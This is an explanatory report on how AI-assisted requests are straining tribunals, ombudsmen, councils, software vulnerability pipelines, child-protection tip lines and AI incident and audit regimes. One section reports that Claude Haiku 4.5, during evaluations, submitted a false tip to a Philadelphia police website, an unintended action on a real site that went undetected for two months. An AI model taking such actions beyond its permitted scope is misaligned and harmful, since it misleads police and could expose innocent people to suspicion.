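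In 87 per cent of the cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. That may be partly because a form with tick boxes looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, whereas officials can often tell when AI wrote a long letter.

Most senders seem to be ordinary people acting in good faith. The exceptions include people in Brazil who claimed disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organised groups in the US that challenged other people's voter registrations in bulk.

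### Judging which services are exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also offer a risk matrix of 13 factors for judging how likely a surge is at a given service and how much damage it would do. Likelihood depends on what AI agents can do, how many people have access to them, how easily they can use the service's website, how much effort a request used to take and how much the applicant stands to gain. Someone expecting a €50 tax refund might not spend an evening on the return, but might well let a chatbot do it. But a limit of one return per person per year caps the growth in returns.

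The damage depends partly on how well the office can absorb extra work, for example whether it receives data in a standard format and can verify identities automatically. It also depends on the office's options for responding, which are more limited if the law requires an individual reply to every request or if the budget assumes many eligible people will never apply. The British government, for instance, bases benefit budgets on past take-up. If AI helps more people claim what they are owed, an office could process every application on time and still run out of money.

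Marta's loan complaint would rank fairly high on several of these factors if she sent it to a European data protection authority, because complaining is free, she can write as much as she likes, and the authority generally has to deal with it. The matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast, since it draws largely on theory and earlier surges, and Schmitz and colleagues did not score their 84 cases to see whether it predicts which services are worst affected.

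### What governments have done so far

In 56 per cent of the cases, governments responded explicitly to the surge, often just by publishing guidance on using AI. In 21 cases (25 per cent) they introduced AI tools of their own, such as software to analyse large numbers of comments on British planning proposals. In 14 cases (17 per cent) they made requests harder to submit. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 13 cases (15 per cent) they redesigned part of the service in small ways. South Korea, for instance, added a way to check whether a case number cited in a lawsuit is genuine.

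Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the strain so far is moderate and that AI-driven requests are unlikely to make government services collapse. They worry more that unprepared offices will restrict access with fees and caps. To avoid this, they recommend finding out in advance which services are exposed, adding digital identity checks to them, and clarifying which restrictions the law allows. An office that knows who is applying can limit requests per person and fill in details it already holds.

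The reassuring part of this conclusion rests mainly on precedent. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether the responses in their dataset worked. A fee or a cap also does little to shorten each request, and length is the more common problem in their cases.

### Australia's Fair Work Commission

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, has published unusually detailed figures. About half of its cases come from dismissed workers. Some claim unfair dismissal, and others bring "general protections" claims, which allege that an employer punished them for reasons such as using a workplace right.

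| Year (July to June) | Cases lodged | Change from previous level |
|---|---|---|
| Typical year before 2023–24 | 30,000 to 31,000 | |
| 2023–24 | 40,190 | At least 30 per cent |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 | 10 per cent |
| 2025–26 (forecast, May 2026) | 53,000 to 54,000 | 20 to 23 per cent |

QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026) attributes the forecast to the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher. Three months earlier, Hatcher had expected 50,000 to 55,000 applications and had told lawyers that "the only reasonable inference which can be drawn" was that AI was the principal cause. The first clue was AI-generated language in the applications, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues guidance note on AI use* (2026) reports that Hatcher has also ruled out the labour market as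 an explanation.

If the forecast is right, the cases above the old level make up about 42 per cent of the 2025–26 total. For AI to explain the whole increase, about that share of all applicants would have to be people who used AI and would not have applied without it. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) cites early results of research for the Commission, which indicate that a "significant proportion" of applicants use AI. Some of them surely would have applied anyway and only wanted help with the wording, but AI could still account for much of the growth.

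The timing also suggests a second cause. The largest percentage rise came in 2023–24, a year that began seven months after ChatGPT's release, when AI text was still rare in American federal complaints. Hatcher says the disruption became clear during 2025, after some earlier signs.

Several other causes are plausible, but each has weaknesses. The Commission's work has been shifting from collective to individual disputes for ten years, which is too gradual to explain a sudden jump. Australia has created new rights for gig workers, but these cannot explain why ordinary unfair dismissal claims are 41 per cent above their three-year average, as the law firm HFW reports in *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*. HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup* reports that Hatcher has called on paid agents, businesses that represent workers for a fee, to behave ethically.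 These agents are unlikely to be the main cause, because the Fair Work Commission says the share of dismissed workers without any representative has risen. That rise fits AI better, since a chatbot can do some of an agent's work.

The Commission is under strain, whatever the cause. Its general manager, Murray Furlong, described the effects in a March 2026 email included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release* (2026). Staff were processing 57 per cent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 per cent. Open cases allocated to members had risen by 45 per cent in a year, and those allocated to staff by 55 per cent. Together with the absolute increases Furlong gives, these percentages imply about 8,100 open cases, up from about 5,400. By Little's law, a case would then stay open for about eight weeks on average, compared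 with about six a year earlier.

Other work also causes some of that delay. A 2020 court decision obliges the Commission to settle some preliminary legal questions before it can help the parties reach an agreement, and the Commission decided about 1,400 of these between July 2023 and December 2025. It also has several large cases about minimum pay and conditions. Furlong was writing to the government department responsible for workplace relations about a budget problem, which gave him a reason to stress pressures outside the Commission's control, so his explanation calls for more caution than his counts.

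### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about pensions, unemployment benefits and disability support, and generally charge claimants no fee. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts attribute most of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and that some letters run to more than 4,000 pages. The country's highest social court has warned that AI-written objections and appeals could permanently overload both the courts and the agencies whose decisions people are contesting, according to *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO.

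A 55 per cent rise in one year exceeds any yearly rise in the Fair Work Commission's total caseload. But the figure covers only some courts, and those with the steepest increases are the most likely to attract attention. Benefit disputes also increase when agencies refuse more applications, for example because unemployment has risen or the rules have become stricter. Counting lawsuits per hundred refusals would help to separate the effect of more refusals from that of a greater willingness to sue. If that rate has jumped while the benefit rules stayed the same, people have become more willing to sue, and AI is a likely reason.

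Schmitz and colleagues write that claimants now contest refusals more often when a lot of money is at stake, because doing so has become easy, but that there is no evidence of a higher chance of success. Even if the success rate stayed the same, 55 per cent more claims would mean 55 per cent more people winning, and social courts exist to hear such people's cases.

### Housing tenants and bank customers

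Complaints to the Housing Ombudsman, which investigates social landlords in England, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The same report says that most of the 84 cases in the dataset follow a similar curve, flat until 2022 and rising ever since. Fewer than a third of the cases have annual figures, which is too few to support that claim.

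A before-and-after comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect on tenants' complaints from the effects of other events around its release in November 2022. That month, a coroner found that mould in a social landlord's flat had caused the death of two-year-old Awaab Ishak. The case received heavy press coverage and led to a law that sets deadlines for landlords to deal with dangerous damp. A month earlier, Parliament had removed a rule that made many tenants wait eight weeks or go through an MP or councillor before the ombudsman would consider their complaint.

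Comparing several ombudsmen is more informative than looking at one, because a housing scandal should not affect complaints about pensions. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, covering sectors from banking and law to hospitals, and found a broad upward trend. The bodies probably share a common cause, which could be AI or, as Rosenbaum points out, a general rise in people's willingness to complain. None of them seems to have formally analysed AI's part in the increase. Some jumps have ordinary explanations. For example, the Pensions Ombudsman had a dip and then a rush of complaints in mid-2023 because its online form had been out of service.

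Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have increased fivefold since 2022, by TechCrunch's count. Four out of five current complaints are therefore above the 2022 level, and AI would have to have written most of the current complaints to explain the whole rise. An American study that Rosenbaum cites found signs of AI text in only 18 per cent of the bureau's complaints, though that figure comes from earlier data and the share has probably grown since. Complaints had also more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

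Much of this growth is in complaints about credit reports, and part of it may come from companies that charge customers to clean up their credit records and send complaints in bulk. These companies used templates long before chatbots, but AI now lets them vary the text easily, so it can be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of bulk filing. The fivefold rise need not have increased the work of the bureau's staff fivefold, because the bureau's system forwards most complaints to companies automatically.

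### Information requests, councils and MPs' offices

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the right to obtain documents from public bodies, published guidance in May 2026 for authorities that receive AI-written requests. Some of these requests are very long and repetitive and contain unrelated demands, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*. In a passage quoted by The MJ, the ICO says AI "may explain" the increase in requests at many authorities in 2025.

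Authorities can already refuse requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. But under the ICO's guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how it was produced, as Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out. A badly worded request from someone with a genuine interest still deserves an answer, and officials have to work out what that person wants. Stockport Council takes a milder approach in *Using AI to contact the council*, asking residents to check that the chatbot has not requested more than they need.

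In November 2026, several reports described similar problems in councils' everyday correspondence. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council in Wales has had a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is still growing. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes public bodies across the UK struggling, with no extra budget, to handle more and longer complaints, some of which rely on invented or irrelevant sources. These reports show that many officials are familiar with the problem, but they are weak evidence of its size, since journalists hear mostly from councils that want to complain about it.

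MPs' offices also report a surge in correspondence. In *The Slop Gap*, an opinion piece for the group ThinkLabour, Davey (2026) argues that the public uses AI to write to politicians but objects when politicians use it to reply, as the MP Mike Reader found. If so, MPs' staff cannot easily use AI to speed up their replies. Many of these letters also add to agencies' work, because an MP who takes up a constituent's problem usually writes to the agency responsible, which may already have the constituent's own complaint.

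mySociety, a charity that runs websites for contacting MPs and requesting information, warns in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) against simply replacing old obstacles with new ones. It would rather turn private requests into shared benefits. For example, if fifty residents ask about the same road scheme, a council could publish the documents once instead of writing fifty replies. This works for information that many people want, but not for a complaint like Marta's, which depends on her own file.

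### What would have to be shown

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects many more civil claims because AI can create them for free. The legal scholars Tomlinson and Meers examine this prediction and Hatcher's statements in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* They think the problem could become serious, but write that it is not yet clear whether, where or to what extent AI is responsible. They also want to know how AI brings people to court, since it might make them realise they have a legal problem, direct them to the right institution, or only help them write.

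According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), the Fair Work Commission's own guidance suggests that chatbots may also give people the confidence to apply by offering a view of their prospects.

Each of these mechanisms would affect the records differently. If AI mainly alerts people to rights they did not know about, there should be more first-time applicants, and their success rate should not fall. If it mainly helps with writing, cases should grow fastest where the procedure requires long documents, and hardly at all where a short form is enough. If it makes people too optimistic, more claims should fail early. An office that receives more good claims needs more capacity, but one that receives hopeless claims might do better to talk to applicants early. The Commission is piloting this approach. Its staff aim to contact both sides within 14 days, and it reports that many cases end quickly.

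Since 20 October 2026 the Commission has also required people to disclose whether they used AI to prepare their documents. If people answer honestly, researchers will be able to compare the outcomes of claims prepared with and without AI. Researchers still won't know which applicants applied only because they could use AI. To find out, the Commission would have to ask applicants, or compare its figures with those of a similar tribunal whose users had less access to chatbots.

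## Vulnerability reports, crime tips and AI incident reports

Tribunals and councils can rarely tell whether a chatbot created a case or only helped to word it. Software maintainers have better evidence, because they test each reported flaw and record whether it was real. Since 2025, some of them have received a great many reports of invented flaws, followed by even more reports of real ones.

Responders who handle tips about child abuse or AI failures also have to check each one before they act. Their backlogs can contain false reports, duplicates and true new reports, which need different remedies. An office can discourage false reports by demanding proof or holding senders responsible, and software can match many duplicates to reports already on file. But somebody still has to deal with the problem described in each true new report.

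### From a reported flaw to a patch

The free program curl, which transfers data over the internet, has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (*The pressure*, 2026). Anyone who thinks they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, can report it to curl's security team. In September 2025 the team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025).

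Several of the software's maintainers usually look at each report. They test the sender's evidence and ask questions, which takes between a few hours and several days. They dismiss most reports and treat some as ordinary bugs that do not affect security. If the vulnerability is real, they agree on its severity with the sender, write a patch, and publish the patch and the severity rating. Users are protected only once they install the new version.

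A published vulnerability gets a number under an international scheme called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US National Vulnerability Database copies the entry within about an hour. Its analysts then add a severity score, the type of error and a list of affected products in a format that software can read. Companies use this information to find out which of their machines need a patch and which to fix first.

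Severity scores are a less reliable guide for triage than they look, because they depend partly on who does the scoring. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), cybersecurity specialists scored 69 vulnerabilities twice, with a different person each time. The two scorers agreed on every component of the score in only eight cases, or 12 per cent. This is a strict test, since two people can differ on one component and still both call a flaw serious.

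### The national database falls behind

The database's backlog began with staffing and funding problems rather than with AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, let the contract for its analysts lapse in February 2024. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also stopped paying a contribution that had covered about half of the budget. NIST signed a new contract in May but did not have a fully trained team until November.

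The backlog grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had promised to clear it by the end of September 2024. That would have required its analysts to process about 6,200 a month, but they had never processed more than 5,000. The inspector general estimated that even a full, trained team could have processed only about 5,300. Meanwhile, CISA started a similar programme, and the two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times.

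AI is a more likely cause of the growth in 2026. The number of vulnerabilities published that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). In May the inspector general had projected just over 60,000 for the year. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people searching code with AI. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it benefits from concern about them, but curl's records support his explanation.

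Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to a Google count that Greig (2026) reported in *Google*. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, or about 3,500 a month, which was 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. At that rate, they could process about a third of the vulnerabilities disclosed in August and would have no time for the backlog.

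On 15 April, NIST (2026) stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability. Its analysts now start with those most likely to do widespread damage, such as vulnerabilities in critical software or ones attackers are already using. The others still appear in the database, but NIST adds details only if a user asks and it has time. NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", so, as with the CFPB, its backlog figures from before and after the change are not comparable. NIST did announce the change openly, though, and Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, admitted that the ability to keep up "is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

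Prioritising the most dangerous flaws makes sense because attackers exploit so few flaws, about 1.4 per cent by VulnCheck's count. That share has stayed stable while the total number of flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has more than doubled too. The priority list works only if analysts act on it quickly. NIST writes that it has always put exploited vulnerabilities first, but the inspector general checked 226 of them and found that analysts had missed a one-working-day target for 34 per cent. The inspector general chose that target because NIST had not set one.

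Some entries in the database describe flaws that do not exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 vulnerabilities from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. One of the invented flaws still had the maximum severity score of 10. Every company that looks for such a flaw in its own systems spends time on it, so checking entries before publication would save far more work than it takes.

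### Worthless reports, then good ones

During 2025 curl received many AI-written reports that described functions and crashes that did not exist. The project paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, so a sender with no technical knowledge could submit whatever a chatbot produced and hope for money. Stenberg first asked senders to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards.

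Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the invented reports had practically disappeared by spring. Ending the rewards probably helped, but AI models had also become much better at finding real flaws. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that their success rate on CyberGym, an academic test of that skill, rose from under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison because it develops the Claude models. Both changes came within a few months, so it is not possible to tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

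According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports in April were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16 per cent of them described confirmed vulnerabilities. That share was the same as before the surge of invented reports, or slightly higher. The maintainers therefore had more genuine vulnerabilities to deal with than ever. By late October they were receiving about ten reports a day, Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026.

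A good report also takes longer to handle than a bad one. In a talk called *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said each report takes hours to days of work, though the fix itself is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. If an average report took one person one working day, a team of seven could not keep up with ten a day even if its members did nothing else. AI tools also make reports longer. Stenberg complains that they are now repetitive and run to hundreds of lines, though they usually include a working demonstration, which used to be difficult for reporters to produce.

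The curl team stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) by Pinggy, a software company. The maintainers needed a rest from reports that were mostly worth reading. Pinggy presents the break as a fight against worthless AI reports, but by Stenberg's account, invented reports had almost stopped by then.

On 26 October they changed the procedure. People now have to submit vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and only the more serious ones stay private. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) acknowledges that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the vulnerabilities. The change should at least reduce duplicates, which have become common because many people run the same tools on the same code.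 People can now check a public list to see whether someone else has already reported a vulnerability.

Curl's maintainers cannot ignore minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE scheme has an appeals process and somebody else will register a real one if they refuse. They have raised the standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and they reject more of the reports that depend on unlikely combinations of settings. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that a lower confirmation rate late in 2026 need not indicate worse reports.

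On 5 November, curl received its largest single batch of reports, 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that the project had joined voluntarily. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on them.

| Verdict | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

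Forty-one of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, so a filter for invented reports would have removed hardly any of them. Handling them was still a poor use of an overloaded team's time, because no user had run into most of the problems. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unresolved. One report was wrong and recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg is considering whether to stay in the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

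### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws its models find in open-source software, the freely available code that many other products depend on. By early November the list had 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed.

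These figures make maintainers look slower than they are. In October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and it named human checking as its bottleneck. Many of the findings were therefore still waiting for review at Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of the record.

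A fairer comparison uses the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic has identified in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That counts only confirmed patches, and some of the reports were recent, so the eventual share should be higher. The same article reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. One kind of flaw may be much harder to fix than the other, but a rich company can assign staff to its own code, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

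Maintainers will soon have less time as well. Finders usually keep a vulnerability secret for a while after reporting it so that the maintainers can write a patch. Anthropic is reducing this period from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). There is a case for hurrying, since Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and its analysts think attackers are using AI to exploit published flaws sooner. But a shorter deadline doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time to work on patches, and finders could help more by sending a tested patch with each report. OSS-Scanner often includes one, and some of its patches were almost exactly what curl needed, though most of the fixes still took human effort.

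### Child-protection tips

American law requires online companies to report suspected sexual exploitation of children to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation, runs it and passes the reports to police around the world. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Companies sent more than 99 per cent of them, and five companies sent over three quarters. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

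NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after looking for abuse images in data it had collected to train AI models. None of Amazon's reports contained information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. Other sources sent about 400,000 reports, still six times the 2024 total. About 182,000 reports, less than 1 per cent of everything the CyberTipline received, involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images.

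All 380,000 reports that Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 concerned copies of files already known to investigators, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, but for months many people took them as evidence of a surge in new AI-generated images. The reporting form contributed to the mistake. Stanford CIS points out that it had one checkbox for generative AI, which a company could tick for old images in training data, newly generated images or a user's written request. Separate checkboxes for these cases would have prevented the misunderstanding with very little extra work.

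NCMEC can handle duplicates more easily than curl can. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, NCMEC's software recognises copies by their hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, so staff do not have to look at them again. This works less well against generative AI, because a newly generated image has no match on file. An analyst has to examine it and may also have to work out whether it shows a real child who needs help.

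### Why urgent tips are hard to recognise

For *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, police forces and NCMEC, and concluded that the main difficulty was telling which reports would lead to a child in danger. Police might receive two reports, each about a person who had uploaded one illegal image. Investigating the first might lead nowhere, while investigating the second might uncover someone who was abusing a child at home. An officer could not tell from the reports which to investigate first, however quickly they read them.

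Missing details make this worse. More than a tenth of companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information to establish where the offence had happened, so NCMEC could not refer them to a particular police force. Several AI companies, including Character Technologies, X.AI and Amazon's AI division, had some of the worst records. The law lets companies decide which details to include, and a company that fears a penalty for not reporting may send a nearly empty report. NCMEC says that Amazon and X.AI improved their reports in early 2026.

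Constitutional rules on searches add another obstacle. If nobody at the company has looked at a file, American police may need a warrant to open it, as Grossman and colleagues explain. A company that relies entirely on automatic detection can therefore save its own staff time and create more work for investigators. [The police could not remove that step by hiring, since it protects users' privacy from the state.] 

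New reporting duties can also raise the number of reports without any rise in crime. A law passed in 2024 made companies report online enticement and child sex trafficking, and reports in those categories rose by 158 and 323 per cent respectively in 2025. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a problem that companies had often failed to report. The new AI incident laws will be hard to judge by the number of reports for the same reason.

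### Who must report AI incidents

The main laws on AI incidents place the duty on developers, and none of them covers every harm that an AI system can cause.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | The developer | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | The national market surveillance authority |
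| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The EU defines a serious incident fairly broadly, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the model at Marta's bank turned women down because of their sex, the provider might have to report it once the rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. SB 53 is much narrower, covering events such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

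So few companies build such models that the American offices are unlikely to receive anything like the CyberTipline's millions of reports. But each report could be hard to assess, and the offices receiving them are not obvious places to find the necessary expertise. California's office mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The EU's AI Office has a safety unit of just over 40 people, who also have to supervise the developers. Neither state has official totals yet, because California must publish anonymised summaries every year only from 2027 and New York's duty has not yet begun.

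### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

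The tip was marked as spam, so it probably took little of detectives' time. A more convincing one could have sent them after an innocent person. The usual remedies for false reports would not have helped much. Police tip lines generally let people stay anonymous because witnesses may be afraid, and requiring every sender to prove their identity would silence some of them. A ban or a fine also has no effect on a model that has not identified its action as wrong. Anthropic, which could prevent such tips at the source, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

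The new reporting laws would probably not have brought the case to light any sooner. Nobody died or was injured, so it seems to fall outside SB 53's definition. The deadlines in California and New York start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one can still report it on time. A developer that monitors its models poorly also has less to report than a careful competitor, because it notices fewer incidents.

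### Volunteer databases

People outside government also collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and a small group of editors, has recorded more than 1,000 incidents, mostly from news articles. It groups articles about the same event under one entry, so fifty stories about one robotaxi crash count as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

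Both databases depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. A celebrity deepfake is likely to appear, while Marta's refused loan would be missing unless a reporter heard about it. The Philadelphia tip could enter such a database only after Anthropic disclosed it. Editors can check whether a story fits their definition of an incident, but they have no power to demand a company's records, and an entry may be no more accurate than the article it is based on.

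A rising number of entries may therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from the press. The databases are better suited to helping developers learn from earlier failures, since one well-described case can be enough for that. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire would need to know how many incidents never made the news.

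## The supply of auditors and certification bodies

Audits can uncover harms that nobody has complained about and no newspaper has covered, so they could fill some of the gaps in complaint figures and incident databases. But few people understand both the legal requirements and the technology well enough to conduct audits. Two laws will soon increase demand for auditors. The EU's AI Act will require outside checks on some AI systems before companies may sell them, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

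### What an auditor does

An auditor starts by establishing which system to examine and which requirements it has to meet. The client then provides documents, data or access to the system. The auditor tests whether the system meets the requirements, reports the findings, and ideally checks later whether the client has fixed the problems.

The expertise an audit requires depends on what the auditor has to determine. A bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 needs only simple arithmetic. If a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply and 40 of every 100 women, the auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and reports an impact ratio of 0.8. Any competent statistician can do this quickly once the employer has supplied the data.

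Suppose a developer states that its safeguards stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon. To judge whether the developer's tests would have revealed the danger, the auditor needs a biologist and someone who knows how to elicit a model's capabilities. Less specialised staff can collect documents, interview managers and check whether the company followed its own procedures, but the specialists have to choose the tests, interpret the results, decide how serious a problem is and judge whether a fix works.

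### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The audits start in 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditing firm must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of AI models. It may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid note-taking and require auditors to read them on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but slow the audit.

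The auditor's report must describe any important departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days but does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The rules do not require auditors to test a model themselves, so an audit firm could do much of the work with generalists who check procedures. Such an audit would need few scarce experts, but it could easily miss that the developer's own safety tests were too weak.

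Nobody seems to have counted the firms that could do a more thorough audit. As a rough guide to demand, suppose ten developers qualify and each audit occupies five specialists for three months. If the audits were spread evenly over the year, they would occupy 12.5 specialists on average, which a few firms could probably hire. If all ten developers wanted their audits in the same quarter, the firms would need 50 at once, equal to more than half the technical staff that Britain's AI Security Institute had in August 2025.

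### Who needs an outside assessment in the EU

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements, before a high-risk AI system goes on sale. The assessment sometimes involves a certification body, usually a private company, which EU law calls a "notified body" once a government has approved it. Often the provider can do the assessment itself (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026). The dates below come from the amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

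| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most standalone systems, such as those for hiring or credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | A certification body, or the provider if it has fully applied official standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the product's certification body | 2 August 2028 |

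The software that turned Marta down would be in the first row, so no outsider would have to examine it before a bank used it. This greatly reduces the number of assessors the EU needs, but leaves regulators more problems to find afterwards.

Delays in official standards increase demand for certification bodies, because a provider of biometric systems can assess its own product only if it fully applies those standards. When the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, it cited the late standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment.

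The supply of approved assessors is still very small. The testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act, for biometric systems. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, accreditation is evidence of competence, but a body may begin assessments under the Act only after a national authority has verified it and notified the European Commission and the other member states. Most additional assessors will probably have to come from bodies that already certify other products, and those that certify medical devices have been short of capacity for years.

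### What happened with medical devices

The EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, after the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone under a quality system approved by a German certification body. Certification bodies had to requalify under the new rules, and only 18 had done so by the end of 2020. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the association of these bodies, gives the following totals.

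| End of year | Designated bodies in the EU | Applications received by Team-NB members since the start | Certificates issued by Team-NB members since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| 2024 | 50 | 20,935 | 9,683 |
| 2025 | 52 | 25,978 | 13,953 |

Some of this growth comes from Team-NB expanding from 16 members to 41. Capacity still grew, but it took years. The bodies had issued one certificate for every nine applications by the end of 2020, and more than one for every two by the end of 2025.

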